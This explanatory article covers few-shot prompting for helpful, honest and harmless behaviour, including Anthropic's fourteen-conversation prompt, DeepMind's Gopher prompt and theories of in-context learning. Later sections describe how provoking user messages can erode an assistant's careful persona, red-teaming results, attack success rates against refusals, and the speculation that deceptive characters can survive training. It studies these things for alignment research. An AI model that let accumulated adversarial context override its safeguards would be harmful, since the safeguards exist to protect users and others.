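# Few-shot prompting for helpful, honest and harmless language model behaviour

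## Base models, few-shot prompts and the three criteria

Few-shot prompting for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour is a way to get a language model to act as a considerate assistant without further training. Someone writes a few example conversations in which an assistant answers well, puts them before the user's message, and lets the model continue the text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, described a fourteen-conversation prompt of this kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They treated it as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods because it was about the simplest thing anyone could do to a raw model.

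Few-shot prompting matters most for a model that does not already behave like an assistant. Most people outside research have never used such a model.

### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

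P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities it assigns to text, so that real text gets a high probability. A base model has had only this training. A tuned model has also been trained on example answers, or on people's preferences between answers, to act as an assistant.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing text the way text usually continues, not for answering questions. The natural-language part of the training data that Askell and colleagues used was 55 per cent filtered web pages and 32 per cent internet books, with Wikipedia, patents and film scripts among the rest. In such material, an answer is only one of the things that can follow a question. On an exam sheet, the next line is another question. On a forum, the person asking goes on to explain their situation, or a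 reply opens by quoting the question.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four ways base models respond to a question: they repeat it, make up further questions, add background to it, or answer it in a way people don't much like, for instance incoherently. The first three are good continuations of a web page, and only the last is a failure to answer well.

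How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or merely carried on writing. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. A short introduction describing a conversation between a user and an assistant made the DeepSeek models and Meta's Llama answer more often. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without this introduction. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that Qwen's pretraining text contained questions joined to their answers.

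*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also warns that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. So a base model from 2025 may be much less raw than one from 2021, even though both are called base models.

### Demonstrations, role labels and stop sequences

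A few-shot prompt narrows the range of likely continuations. For example, a prompt might open with the label "Human:" and the question "How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth?", followed by the label "Assistant:" and the reply "Freeze it, scrape off what you can, then iron the rest through paper." In a second pair of the same form, the human asks whether it will rain in Leeds on Saturday, and the assistant answers that it has no access to forecasts and suggests the Met Office. The prompt ends with "Human:" and the real user's question, then "Assistant:" with nothing after it.

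The most likely continuation is now an answer, similar in length and style to the earlier ones. Each question and its answer form a demonstration, though in longer prompts a demonstration can be a whole conversation. Many prompts also contain rules text, a passage that describes the assistant or lists its principles, but the made-up prompt above does not.

The role labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" show whose turn it is and also help the software end a reply. In the pattern the prompt sets up, another human message follows every answer, so a base model will finish its reply and then write the user's next question too. The software therefore checks for a particular string, called a stop sequence, and ends the reply when it appears. In the interface that Askell and colleagues built, the stop sequence was "Human:".

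This implementation detail can outweigh the effect being measured. When the Anthropic researchers measured how toxic their models' text was, the prompted models tended to add a grateful reply from an imaginary user, such as "Thanks! This looks great!" These replies lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did. The researchers had to block the label that starts a user's turn to get a usable measurement.

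A model without a prompt produces text X with probability P(X), and the same model with prompt C, its weights unchanged, produces it with probability P(X | C). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this kind of adaptation in-context learning. They distinguished three settings. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or just recognises a pattern from its training.

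"As many as will fit" refers to the context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once. The prompt and the user's conversation share this window, so a longer prompt leaves less room for the conversation. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, while the Anthropic models' held 8,192. The fourteen conversations required the larger window because they ran to 4,600 words, more than twice what GPT-3's could hold.

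The number of "shots" in a prompt normally means the number of examples of the task being tested. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic prompt as 14-shot. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same prompt but calls it zero-shot, presumably because none of the conversations is an example of the paper's classification tasks. A "zero-shot" baseline can therefore contain thousands of words of example model behaviour.

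### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues proposed that the demonstrations should show an AI system being helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), and they defined a system as aligned if it meets these three criteria. They chose these criteria because the words are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system, but they acknowledged that the words leave much vague.

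A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can, provided the task isn't harmful. It asks for details when it needs them. Ideally it also redirects misguided requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language.

To meet the definition of honesty, the assistant should give accurate information and be calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be true. It should convey its uncertainty without misleading anyone. It should also be honest about its own abilities and knowledge, and as far as possible about its internal state. Askell and colleagues add that imitating the replies expected of a humble and honest expert is not enough.

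That last condition is awkward for prompting, which relies on imitation. In the made-up example, a base model will tend to copy the disclaimer in the weather reply whether or not the system around it has a forecast service attached, because the demonstration contains no information about the system. The Anthropic researchers also had the opposite case in mind, where a model implies it can book a flight when it can't.

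A harmless assistant avoids being offensive or discriminatory, openly or through subtext. It politely declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises such requests when they are disguised. It takes care where its advice could have serious consequences. What counts as harm varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is using the assistant and where. Askell and colleagues leave responsibility for defining harm to whoever deploys the system.

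The criteria can conflict. The standard example is a request for help building a bomb, where helping the person who asks means harming somebody else. Askell and colleagues distinguish such conflicts between people from conflicts within one person's interests, as when honest feedback hurts the feelings of the person who wanted it. They argue that the single-person conflicts are superficial. If harm is never in someone's best interest, and failing to serve that interest is itself a harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same thing, and honesty reduces to them as well because people value it. This argument doesn't resolve conflicts between people, where somebody has to decide whose interests the assistant serves. Askell and colleagues keep the three terms for practical reasons, and they considered adding a fourth, "handleable", for a system that responds to feedback and carries out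 instructions as intended.

Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful. An evasive model will therefore score well on harmlessness, so a fall in harmful output means little unless helpfulness is measured too.

### What counts as untuned

Researchers usually report the effect of prompting as a gain over an untuned model. "Untuned model" can mean at least three different set-ups, and the size of the gain depends on which one they chose.

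Without a prompt, the base model receives only the test text. Askell and colleagues ran their toxicity baseline this way, on 1,000 sentence openings from a public collection called RealToxicityPrompts. The prompted models, however, saw each opening inside a request to complete it with something non-toxic, and the assistant's line already contained a promise of a non-harmful completion. The drop in toxicity is therefore the joint effect of the prompt's fourteen conversations and an explicit request, and these figures can't separate the two.

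A bare question template adds markers that show where the question ends and the answer should begin, but it demonstrates nothing. Lin and colleagues used one as the baseline for URIAL, their own prompt of rules text and three carefully styled demonstrations. They had GPT-4 score helpfulness and ChatGPT score safety, both out of 5. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Input to the base model | Helpfulness | Safety |
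|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |

URIAL improves safety by 2.72 points and helpfulness by 1.17 points over the template. Its gains over the plain demonstrations are smaller, at 2.32 points for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness.

The most demanding baseline is a single example conversation that shows the model the layout. Askell and colleagues used it when people compared models in live conversation, because a model with no prompt would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop sequence. Ganguli and colleagues did the same for what they call their plain language model. This baseline seems the fairest for measuring what good examples add beyond format, but it can hide part of the effect, since one conversation may already set the tone. With the larger Llama-2-70b, Lin and colleagues got a safety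 score of 1.50 from the bare template and 4.88 from rules text plus a single demonstration about renewable energy.

In Anthropic's 2021 tests, the fourteen conversations reduced harmful output. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had people try to provoke harmful output (red teaming). They found that the model prompted with the fourteen conversations was not significantly harder to provoke than the model prompted with one, which they describe as inconsistent with the earlier results. The baseline may explain some of the inconsistency, but the tests were also very different.

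Decoding settings also affect a base model's score. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noted that the settings in the URIAL experiments always selected the most probable token and penalised repetition. They ran the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 with those settings and no demonstrations. On MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, it reached 6.61 on the first question of each conversation, against 7.00 with URIAL. A study that used these settings only for the prompted model would have credited the prompt with a much larger gain. However, MT-Bench barely tests for harm, where Lin and colleagues found the largest gap.

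Demonstrations lower some models' scores instead of raising them. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks, where it averaged 38.2 per cent with the bare question, 23.8 per cent with four demonstrations, and 0.0 per cent with an introduction that describes a user and an assistant. The wording of the question can also differ between base and tuned models. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), tuned models get a direct question and base models get a statement to complete. This is sensible, but it means the two groups differ in more than their training.

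### Where such prompts are used now

Researchers still use few-shot prompts to study base models. Wen and colleagues used the 2021 Anthropic prompt as a baseline on Llama 3 base models, in tasks that included judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. Accuracy was often no better than guessing. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports tests of five base models on school maths and medical calculation, with and without worked examples. It states that the examples help, but scores fell in five of its ten comparisons. With examples, Llama-3B rose from 56.7 to 73.9 per cent on school maths but dropped from 62.1 to 46.4 per cent on medical problems.

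Few-shot prompts can also help produce training data. In *BARE* (2025), a base model given a few examples writes the first drafts because its output varies more than a tuned model's. A tuned model then makes the drafts more realistic. Developers can also add demonstrations to a tuned model's prompt as extra protection on top of its training.

Developers of public assistants tune their models rather than relying on a few-shot prompt alone. Wen and colleagues describe current practice as further training on human demonstrations or preference feedback. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and about 3 million preference judgements, far more than any prompt contains.

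## What the first prompts contained

In *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*, jareddk made the full text of the HHH prompt public on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the instructions for the contractors who chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between their replies. The prompt takes about twenty minutes to read.

### Ninety words of rules and fourteen conversations

The prompt opens with five sentences of rules, about ninety of its 4,600 words. They introduce a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The assistant takes on almost any request, avoids saying anything untrue, and adds a caveat when it isn't sure. To balance this, the last sentence adds that the assistant is practical and doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being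 useful.

Helpfulness and honesty appear by name, but harmlessness doesn't. The closest thing to a limit is the word "almost". The contractors were likewise told to pick the most helpful and honest reply, with no mention of harm.

A line of five hyphens follows the rules text and each conversation, including the last one, so a real user's first message opens what amounts to a fifteenth conversation. Every turn starts with "Human:" or "Assistant:". The conversations cover these subjects:

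| Subject | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Salt in pasta water | Asks what the user means, then suggests a taste test |
| Abstract of a physics paper | Explains it in plainer words |
| June 1996 election in Bangladesh | Recommends looking it up, then answers with heavy caveats |
| Essay on the space programme | Writes a draft and revises it |
| A poem sceptical of marriage | Supplies one by Yeats and warns that its memory may be wrong |
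| Nested dictionaries in Python | Asks two questions, then writes the code |
| A family quarrel about Thomas Jefferson | Asks what happened, then confirms an unwelcome fact |
| A verse by Emily Brontë | Offers an interpretation |
| A message after a job interview | Guesses that it's good news but won't promise |
| A friend's parenting | Asks questions and gives very little advice |
| A tingling hand | Checks for warning signs and suggests urgent care |
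| Whether women should be housewives | Declines to rule on it and reports the UN's position |
| Learning to program | Teaches a print statement and a loop |
| Paraphrasing a paragraph | Shortens it, then restores a detail |

The conversations about parenting and the tingling hand together take up more than a third of the prompt. In the parenting conversation, the assistant replies fifteen times, mostly by asking questions or restating what the user has just said, as a counsellor would.

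Several of the imaginary users express thanks or approval, and the one with the tingling hand ends by praising the assistant's suggestion. These lines may partly explain why Anthropic's models invented grateful users during the toxicity tests, though polite thanks are also common in ordinary web text.

### What the conversations demonstrate

In the first conversation, a user asks whether it's important to add salt when making spaghetti. The assistant asks if they mean the cooking water, then gives the usual advice. When the user objects that they'll be adding sauce anyway, the assistant admits that it doesn't know for sure and suggests cooking two small pots, one with salt and one without.

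In five of the fourteen conversations, the assistant starts by asking what the user means or wants. This is useful before writing code, as when the assistant asks which character should join the dictionary keys. The user's question about pasta hardly needed clarifying, though, and a model that copies the habit could become tiresome.

Asked about the Bangladesh election, the assistant first recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is uncertain and it doesn't want to mislead anyone. The user has no internet access and asks for whatever it remembers. The assistant then offers its recollections as questions, asking whether this was the second election that year and whether the Awami League won 146 of the 300 seats, and it asks the user to check. A model learns from this conversation to warn the user and then answer anyway, which is more helpful than stopping at the warning.

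The space programme essay shows how to respond to a request for revision. The user supplies three bullet points, gets a short draft, and asks for more emphasis on technology and industry and on how people overlook them. The assistant doesn't defend the first draft. It reuses some of the sentences, adds passages on computers and new materials, and presents the inspiration of the moon landings as a practical benefit because inspired students went on to join technology companies.

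The medical conversation is the most ambitious. The user has had a tingling left hand for three weeks, their doctor is on holiday, and the office staff told them to go to the emergency room. The assistant first says that it has no medical expertise and that people should always consult a doctor. It asks about other symptoms, pastes in a standard list of reasons to seek emergency care, and asks whether the tingling began suddenly. None of the warning signs applies, so it guesses that this isn't an emergency and suggests an urgent-care appointment. It adds that the staff may have been so cautious because numbness on one side can be a sign of a stroke.

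Here the assistant is cautious because it lacks training, but it still gives an answer. Many users would prefer this to being told only to see a doctor. It is also the riskiest pattern in the prompt for a model to copy, because the imaginary patient has no other symptoms, while a real patient might have some and not mention them.

In one conversation, a parent is angry that their daughter criticised Thomas Jefferson at Thanksgiving. The assistant offers to talk about Jefferson or the daughter, and suggests that perhaps she was just being rebellious. When the parent asks whether Jefferson had a lot of slaves and treated them badly, the assistant confirms it and adds that normal behaviour was very different in his day.

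This example shows the assistant disagreeing without lecturing, but the assistant is too gentle. The daughter was right, yet the assistant first suggested that she was rebelling. It also didn't correct the parent's claim that Jefferson wrote most of the Constitution. Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence, and he was in Paris as a diplomat when the convention wrote the Constitution.

### How Anthropic wrote it

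Two of the Anthropic researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before the team had built any of its tests. Askell and colleagues state that nobody carefully designed it or optimised it to score well. Any later gains are more believable because the two researchers can't have written the conversations to match the test questions. However, the team later wrote its own main test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the prompt and the test may still reflect the same tastes.

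Askell and colleagues note that none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, resisting manipulation or taking a stand against bad behaviour. They still saw prompted models avoid harmful behaviour fairly often, which they attribute to the "personality" the prompt gives the assistant.

The conversation about housewives comes closest to a refusal. The user asks whether women should stay home, and the assistant won't tell people what they should do on moral questions that cultures disagree about. It offers instead to describe how different societies have answered. After the user complains twice, the assistant reports that, according to the United Nations, women have the right to work outside the home and to choose whether to marry. A model would have to generalise a long way from declining to give an opinion to declining a request for a bomb recipe.

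### Honest manner, wrong facts

Askell and colleagues describe the assistant in the prompt as always polite, helpful and accurate. It is polite throughout, but some of its statements are wrong, and its caution doesn't line up well with its errors:

| Statement in the prompt | Assistant's caution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The Awami League won 146 of 300 seats in June 1996 | Strong | Correct |
| Yeats wrote "The Collarbone of a Hair" | Mild | Wrong title |
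| Python's name is arbitrary | Mild | Wrong; it comes from Monty Python |
| Conformal field theories are a modified special case of the strong force | None | Wrong |
| A sample Python loop | None | Doesn't run |

The Yeats poem is about a hare, as the lines the assistant quotes make obvious. The title is misspelled, though the assistant warns that it may not have remembered the poem correctly. The loop fails because it starts with "For", and Python's keyword is "for". A beginner who typed in this lesson would get an error from their second piece of code.

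The physics mistake is more serious. A conformal field theory is a quantum theory that stays the same under changes of scale and, more generally, under transformations that preserve angles. This broad class includes theories of magnets at the temperature where they lose their magnetism, which have nothing to do with the strong force that binds quarks together. The theory in the abstract is related to the theory of the strong force, so the assistant has garbled something true about one example. The assistant expresses no doubt, although under the rules text it should add caveats when it isn't sure.

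A few false sentences probably do little direct damage, since hardly any users will ask about conformal field theory. If the model mainly uses the conversations to determine what kind of text should come next, their manner matters more than their facts. That manner may do harm, because the assistant in the prompt doubts itself about election results and quoted verse but is confident about explanations and code. A model that continues this pattern will express doubt according to the type of question, whether or not it knows the answer.

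That's a reasonable rule of thumb, since exact figures and quotations are easy to get wrong, but it doesn't meet Askell and colleagues' definition of calibration. The person who wrote the election reply got every detail right, so they presumably knew the answer or looked it up, and only pretended to remember it vaguely. Whether a reply is honest depends on the knowledge of the system giving it, and fixed demonstrations can't take that into account. Askell and colleagues recognise a related weakness in their honesty test, which uses a fixed set of preferred answers.

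### The Gopher prompt

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) includes the prompt that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used to get conversation out of Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. They called the prompted model Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. The prompt is roughly 800 tokens long. Gopher's context window was the same size as GPT-3's, so the HHH prompt would not have fit in it.

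The Gopher prompt works in nearly the same way as Anthropic's. The labels are "User:" and "Gopher:", the user's label is the stop sequence, and replies also have a maximum length.

DeepMind's rules text is also five sentences long. It describes Gopher as highly knowledgeable, intelligent and built to be "respectful, polite and inclusive". It also states without qualification that Gopher always tells the truth, whereas Anthropic's rules text says only that its assistant will try and will give caveats.

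The demonstrations form a single conversation of thirteen exchanges, mostly with replies of one or two sentences. The user asks who the American president is, types gibberish, asks when the French Revolution happened, and has Gopher rearrange an equation. Some exchanges illustrate the rules text. When the user asks whether Joe Biden is a better president than the last one, Gopher answers that its training left it without opinions on political, social or religious issues. When the user asks it to complete "Man is to doctor as woman is to", it answers "doctor" and remarks that less sophisticated AI systems might have said "nurse".

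Both prompts happen to include a question about tingling. In DeepMind's prompt, the user has tingling in the right leg, and Gopher replies that it isn't a doctor and that it's always best to ask one. In Anthropic's, the assistant discusses a tingling hand over ten replies and ends with a recommendation. DeepMind's version is safer but much less useful, and a weak model could imitate it far more easily without saying anything dangerous.

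The general knowledge in the Gopher prompt is sound, at least for 2021, but Gopher's statements about itself are less accurate. It says it was trained to avoid political opinions, but the model was a base model without that training, and the prompt was there to produce the behaviour. Gopher also says its creators paid special attention to avoiding biased answers, yet Rae and colleagues found signs of gender and occupation bias when they tested the model without the prompt. Near the end, it calls itself a genius that can do pretty much anything safe and inclusive. These are poor demonstrations of honesty by Anthropic's definition, which covers a system's claims about its own abilities.

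A rule that the assistant always tells the truth doesn't give the model facts it lacks. In one of DeepMind's sample conversations, Gopher names the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open and gets a famous equation wrong. When asked whether it is uncertain about any of its answers so far, it answers no. In another, it offers to look things up and then appears to do so, although it had no way to. Rae and colleagues reported that successes and failures were equally easy to find, and stressed that the prompted system was still just a language model.

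Like Anthropic's prompt, DeepMind's contains no refusal of a dangerous request. Gopher declines to answer questions about politics or diagnose the user's leg, but nobody in the prompt asks it for help hurting someone.

### The assistant as a character

Askell and colleagues wrote that a model given a suitable prompt will take on the style and persona implied by the text. On this view, the fourteen conversations work like a script from which the model has to infer a character. In *the void*, an essay on the nature and history of the HHH assistant, nostalgebraist (2025) took the idea further and argued that the assistant's creators had left this character badly underspecified. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist suggested that most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants were either chosen by people early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or produced by models filling in details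 that nobody had written.

The published prompt supports the charge that the assistant was underspecified. The assistant has no name, maker or history, and no user asks what it is. Its hazy memory and lack of medical training could also describe a person. One reader discussing *the void* compared the task to co-writing a dialogue in which you play a "xyzzy", an alien species. You might know about the planet's climate and what xyzzys commonly say, but you'd still have to invent an answer if someone asked about your favourite video games. The model likewise has to invent an answer when a user asks the assistant something that the fourteen conversations don't cover.

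The Gopher prompt fills part of this gap. The prompt has Gopher say that it runs in a data centre and works by predicting the next word. nostalgebraist thinks this is a poor self-description, partly because it's circular. A model that has to predict what a next-word predictor would say gets almost no guidance from the description.

*alignment fine tuning is character writing* describes an informal trial of how much text a model needs to play a character, using one from the author's own short story. The model couldn't play her well from a brief description, but with the whole story in the prompt it could answer as her in situations far from the plot. The essay adds that a base model given only a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes. This is one author's experience with one character, but it suggests that the HHH prompt's 4,500 words of dialogue do much more to define the assistant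 than its list of adjectives.

nostalgebraist's remedy is to write the character fully and seriously, so that helpfulness follows from who the character is and needs no separate training. One objection in the discussion was that developers kept the three criteria sparse for a reason. They feel entitled to weed out obviously bad behaviour, but they are much less sure that they should decide what kind of person to put in its place. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, questioned the contrast with people, who also play different characters in different company. Anthropic has since set out a similar view of its own, the persona selection model, in which the traits of a simulated Assistant character largely determine how an AI assistant behaves. It claims no originality for the idea and lists nostalgebraist among its predecessors.

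The essay also argues that if models fill in missing details from what people have written about AI, then gloomy writing about dangerous AI could help bring such AI about. The commenter evhub agreed with most of the essay but not with this. His toy example has only two possible personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of dangerous AI in the pretraining text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, a factor of about four, while later training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure.

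Another commenter replied that many different characters, including deceptive ones, would behave well throughout that training, and that the pretraining text could influence which of them the model ends up with. Neither side offered measurements. Evhub's argument applies only to tuned models. The models behind the two 2021 prompts had no later training to correct the character if it was wrong, so the pretraining text had to supply whatever the prompt left out.

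## How example conversations change what a model writes

No prompt can contain an answer to every request, so a prompted model must draw most of what it writes from its pretraining. Researchers have two main explanations for what the demonstrations contribute. The first is that the demonstrations are evidence about who is writing, and the model continues the text as that writer would. The second is that the model copies the demonstrations' format and style. Both explanations predict a sensible answer to a question about candle wax, but their predictions differ for requests unlike anything in the prompt, such as a request for help with a crime.

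### Prompting compared with training on the prompt

A model given a prompt C samples its reply X from P(X | C), the probability that X follows C. Its weights don't change, so neither does P(X), the probabilities it gives to text in general. Fine-tuning the model on C also makes the text of C more probable, but Askell and colleagues explain that the result differs because fine-tuning moves P(X) closer to the kind of text in C.

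One example is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item, followed by 65. If the model was fine-tuned on the list instead, it is not particularly likely to start at 64, but it learns to continue counting when given the start of a sequence.

Fine-tuning on the HHH prompt should make a model more likely to write conversations about salted pasta water and Thomas Jefferson. A model with the prompt in its context instead continues from those conversations and writes the next one. Fine-tuning on such a short text can also damage a model's other abilities. Askell and colleagues found that prompting can work better than fine-tuning when the dataset is very small.

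C is the text that comes before the reply, so it grows during a conversation. After three exchanges it contains the demonstrations, three messages from the user and the model's replies. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses the term "belief shift" for a change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c) as context c builds up. The term applies whether someone is trying to persuade the model or the model is reading material for a task. A user who tries to talk an assistant out of its good behaviour adds to C, as did the person who wrote the demonstrations.

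### Inferring who is writing

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) were the first to explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Bayesian inference is the standard rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in.

Their starting point is that ordinary documents hang together. A Wikipedia biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the rest of the page better if it works out from the first sentences what kind of page it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. The probability of an output is then a sum over all the concepts the model might be dealing with:

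P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

In a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", each complete line makes it more probable that the text is about nationalities. That concept comes to carry most of the weight in the model's prediction, and "Polish" becomes the most probable next word. The examples select a concept that the model already had from pretraining, without teaching it anything about Curie.

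Few-shot prompts join separate examples in ways that real documents don't. For instance, one example may end with "German" and the next begin with "Mahatma Gandhi", a jump no real biography would make. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a model can still infer the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the unnatural transitions remove. Longer examples provide more information, and the questions contribute as well as the answers. On this theory, the HHH prompt is well built because its conversations average more than 300 words.

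The proof assumes an idealised kind of text, so Xie and colleagues generated an artificial language with five concepts and trained small models on 1,000 documents of it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with the length of each example. Examples didn't help when all the training documents shared one concept, or when the prompt used a concept that wasn't in the training documents. If real models work the same way, a prompt can select a considerate assistant only if the pretraining text included something close to one.

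Nothing in this artificial language resembles a person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the step from concepts to characters most clearly in *The Persona Selection Model*, the account of Anthropic's view mentioned earlier. They describe Anthropic's fourteen conversations as conditioning a predictive model so that its most probable continuations are helpful replies. To predict the effects of training on a reply y to a message x, they ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. The same question works for a demonstration in a prompt, where the hidden concept is the sort of assistant who would suggest cooking two pots of pasta to see which tastes better.

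### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, before any demonstrations, the odds are 1 to 49 that the assistant in a transcript is careful and not careless, a probability of 2 per cent. Suppose also that a careful assistant is three times as likely as a careless one to produce each demonstration. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by three each time:

odds after n demonstrations = (1/49) × 3ⁿ

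After one demonstration, the odds are 3 to 49, a probability of about 6 per cent. After three, they are 27 to 49, or about 36 per cent. After eight, they are 6,561 to 49, or over 99 per cent.

Now let the user send four provoking messages, each ten times as likely to appear in a transcript with a careless assistant. Each message divides the odds by ten:

| Demonstrations | Careful assistant, before provocation | After four provoking messages |
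|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.006% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 99.999% | 91% |

An assistant given eight demonstrations behaves almost the same as one given fourteen until it is provoked, after which they differ by about 90 percentage points. If this account is right, an experimenter who tests only with calm questions will conclude that the last six demonstrations are useless, even though they keep the assistant careful under pressure. Each provoking message cancels about 2.1 demonstrations, and a fifth message would leave the fourteen-demonstration assistant with roughly even odds of staying careful.

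An existing result seems to contradict this prediction. When Ganguli and colleagues had people provoke models, fourteen example conversations gave no significant advantage over one. However, the arithmetic relies on generous assumptions. It treats every demonstration as independent evidence, although the same two people wrote all fourteen of Anthropic's. It also allows for only two kinds of assistant and gives the eighth demonstration as much weight as the first.

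### How the evidence adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of arithmetic on real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set associated with a personality or outlook that models rarely adopt by default, such as psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism. The prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether the assistant would say a particular statement and the assistant answered yes or no in character. The researchers then measured the probability of an in-character answer to a new statement.

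As examples accumulated, that probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Repeated multiplication of the odds produces this S-shape too, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula in which later examples count for less:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. When α is zero, the formula reduces to the one in the worked example. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' probabilities on data not used to fit it.

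The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a vector representing the personality to the model's internal activations. This moved the S-curve sideways, as changing the odds before the first example would. By adding a term for this shift to the formula, they could predict how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the personality.

Copying format alone doesn't easily explain these results. Half of the in-character answers were yes and half were no, so a model that repeated one word would have been right only half the time. To do better, it had to connect the content of each statement with the personality. However, these were tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters giving one-word answers, which is very different from a base model writing whole replies. The examples were also consistent with one another, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a user's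 messages conflict with them.

Diminishing returns greatly weaken the effect in the worked example. Suppose α has an illustrative value of one half, so evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Fourteen demonstrations then count as about 3.7, and the careful assistant reaches only 55 per cent. The odds after fourteen demonstrations are about 20 times the odds after one, compared with 1.6 million times originally. An advantage that small would be much easier to miss in a red-teaming study.

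The starting odds matter as well. If a base model has seen many chatbot transcripts in pretraining, the odds that it will write as the careful assistant might start at 1 to 1, and a single demonstration would raise the probability to 75 per cent. That could be why one example was enough to give Llama-2-70b a high safety score in Lin and colleagues' tests, though their prompt also contained written rules.

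Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, use a different theory, in-context alignment, to work out how much evidence a refusal needs. It builds on work by von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can process the examples in its context much as gradient descent training would, without changing its stored weights. Wei and colleagues apply this to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In their theory, a remark in that thinking such as "making a bomb is harmful" acts like a demonstration because it pairs a concept with a verdict.

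If a request embeds one harmful goal among k harmless concepts, the number of safety remarks needed for a refusal provably grows at least in proportion to k. The worked example is similar, since each additional provoking message requires 2.1 more demonstrations.

In tests on Qwen-3-1.7B, safety remarks made up a larger share of the model's thinking when it refused than when an attack succeeded. From the simplest of three levels of attack to the most complex, this share fell from 55 to 25 per cent in refusals, while the attacks' success rate rose from 9 to 58 per cent. These results fit the theorem but don't show that the remarks cause the refusals, since a model that was already going to refuse would presumably write more about harm anyway. The model also wrote the remarks itself, so the evidence applies to demonstrations in a prompt only by analogy.

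### Copying format and style

According to the copying explanation, which assumes no hidden writer, the model reproduces the examples' labels, reply lengths, polite openings and caveats. The substance of its answers comes from its weights and would be the same without the examples. Marks and colleagues mention a broader version of this view, in which AI assistants are shallow systems that match a user's input to patterns in their training data. Lin and colleagues' finding that base and tuned models differ mainly in stylistic words is often taken as support for it. If copying fully explains the effect of demonstrations, they should work almost as well with their answers swapped around.

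Some results count against exact inference. Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, so the order of the demonstrations should hardly matter. Yet when Xie and colleagues put sets of four examples in all 24 orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 per cent, even though they had designed the language to suit their theory. In some settings the models did better with no examples than with a few. The researchers suggest that the unusual structure of a prompt distracts the model at first. These results mean that models infer the concept only roughly, though they don't prove that models copy.

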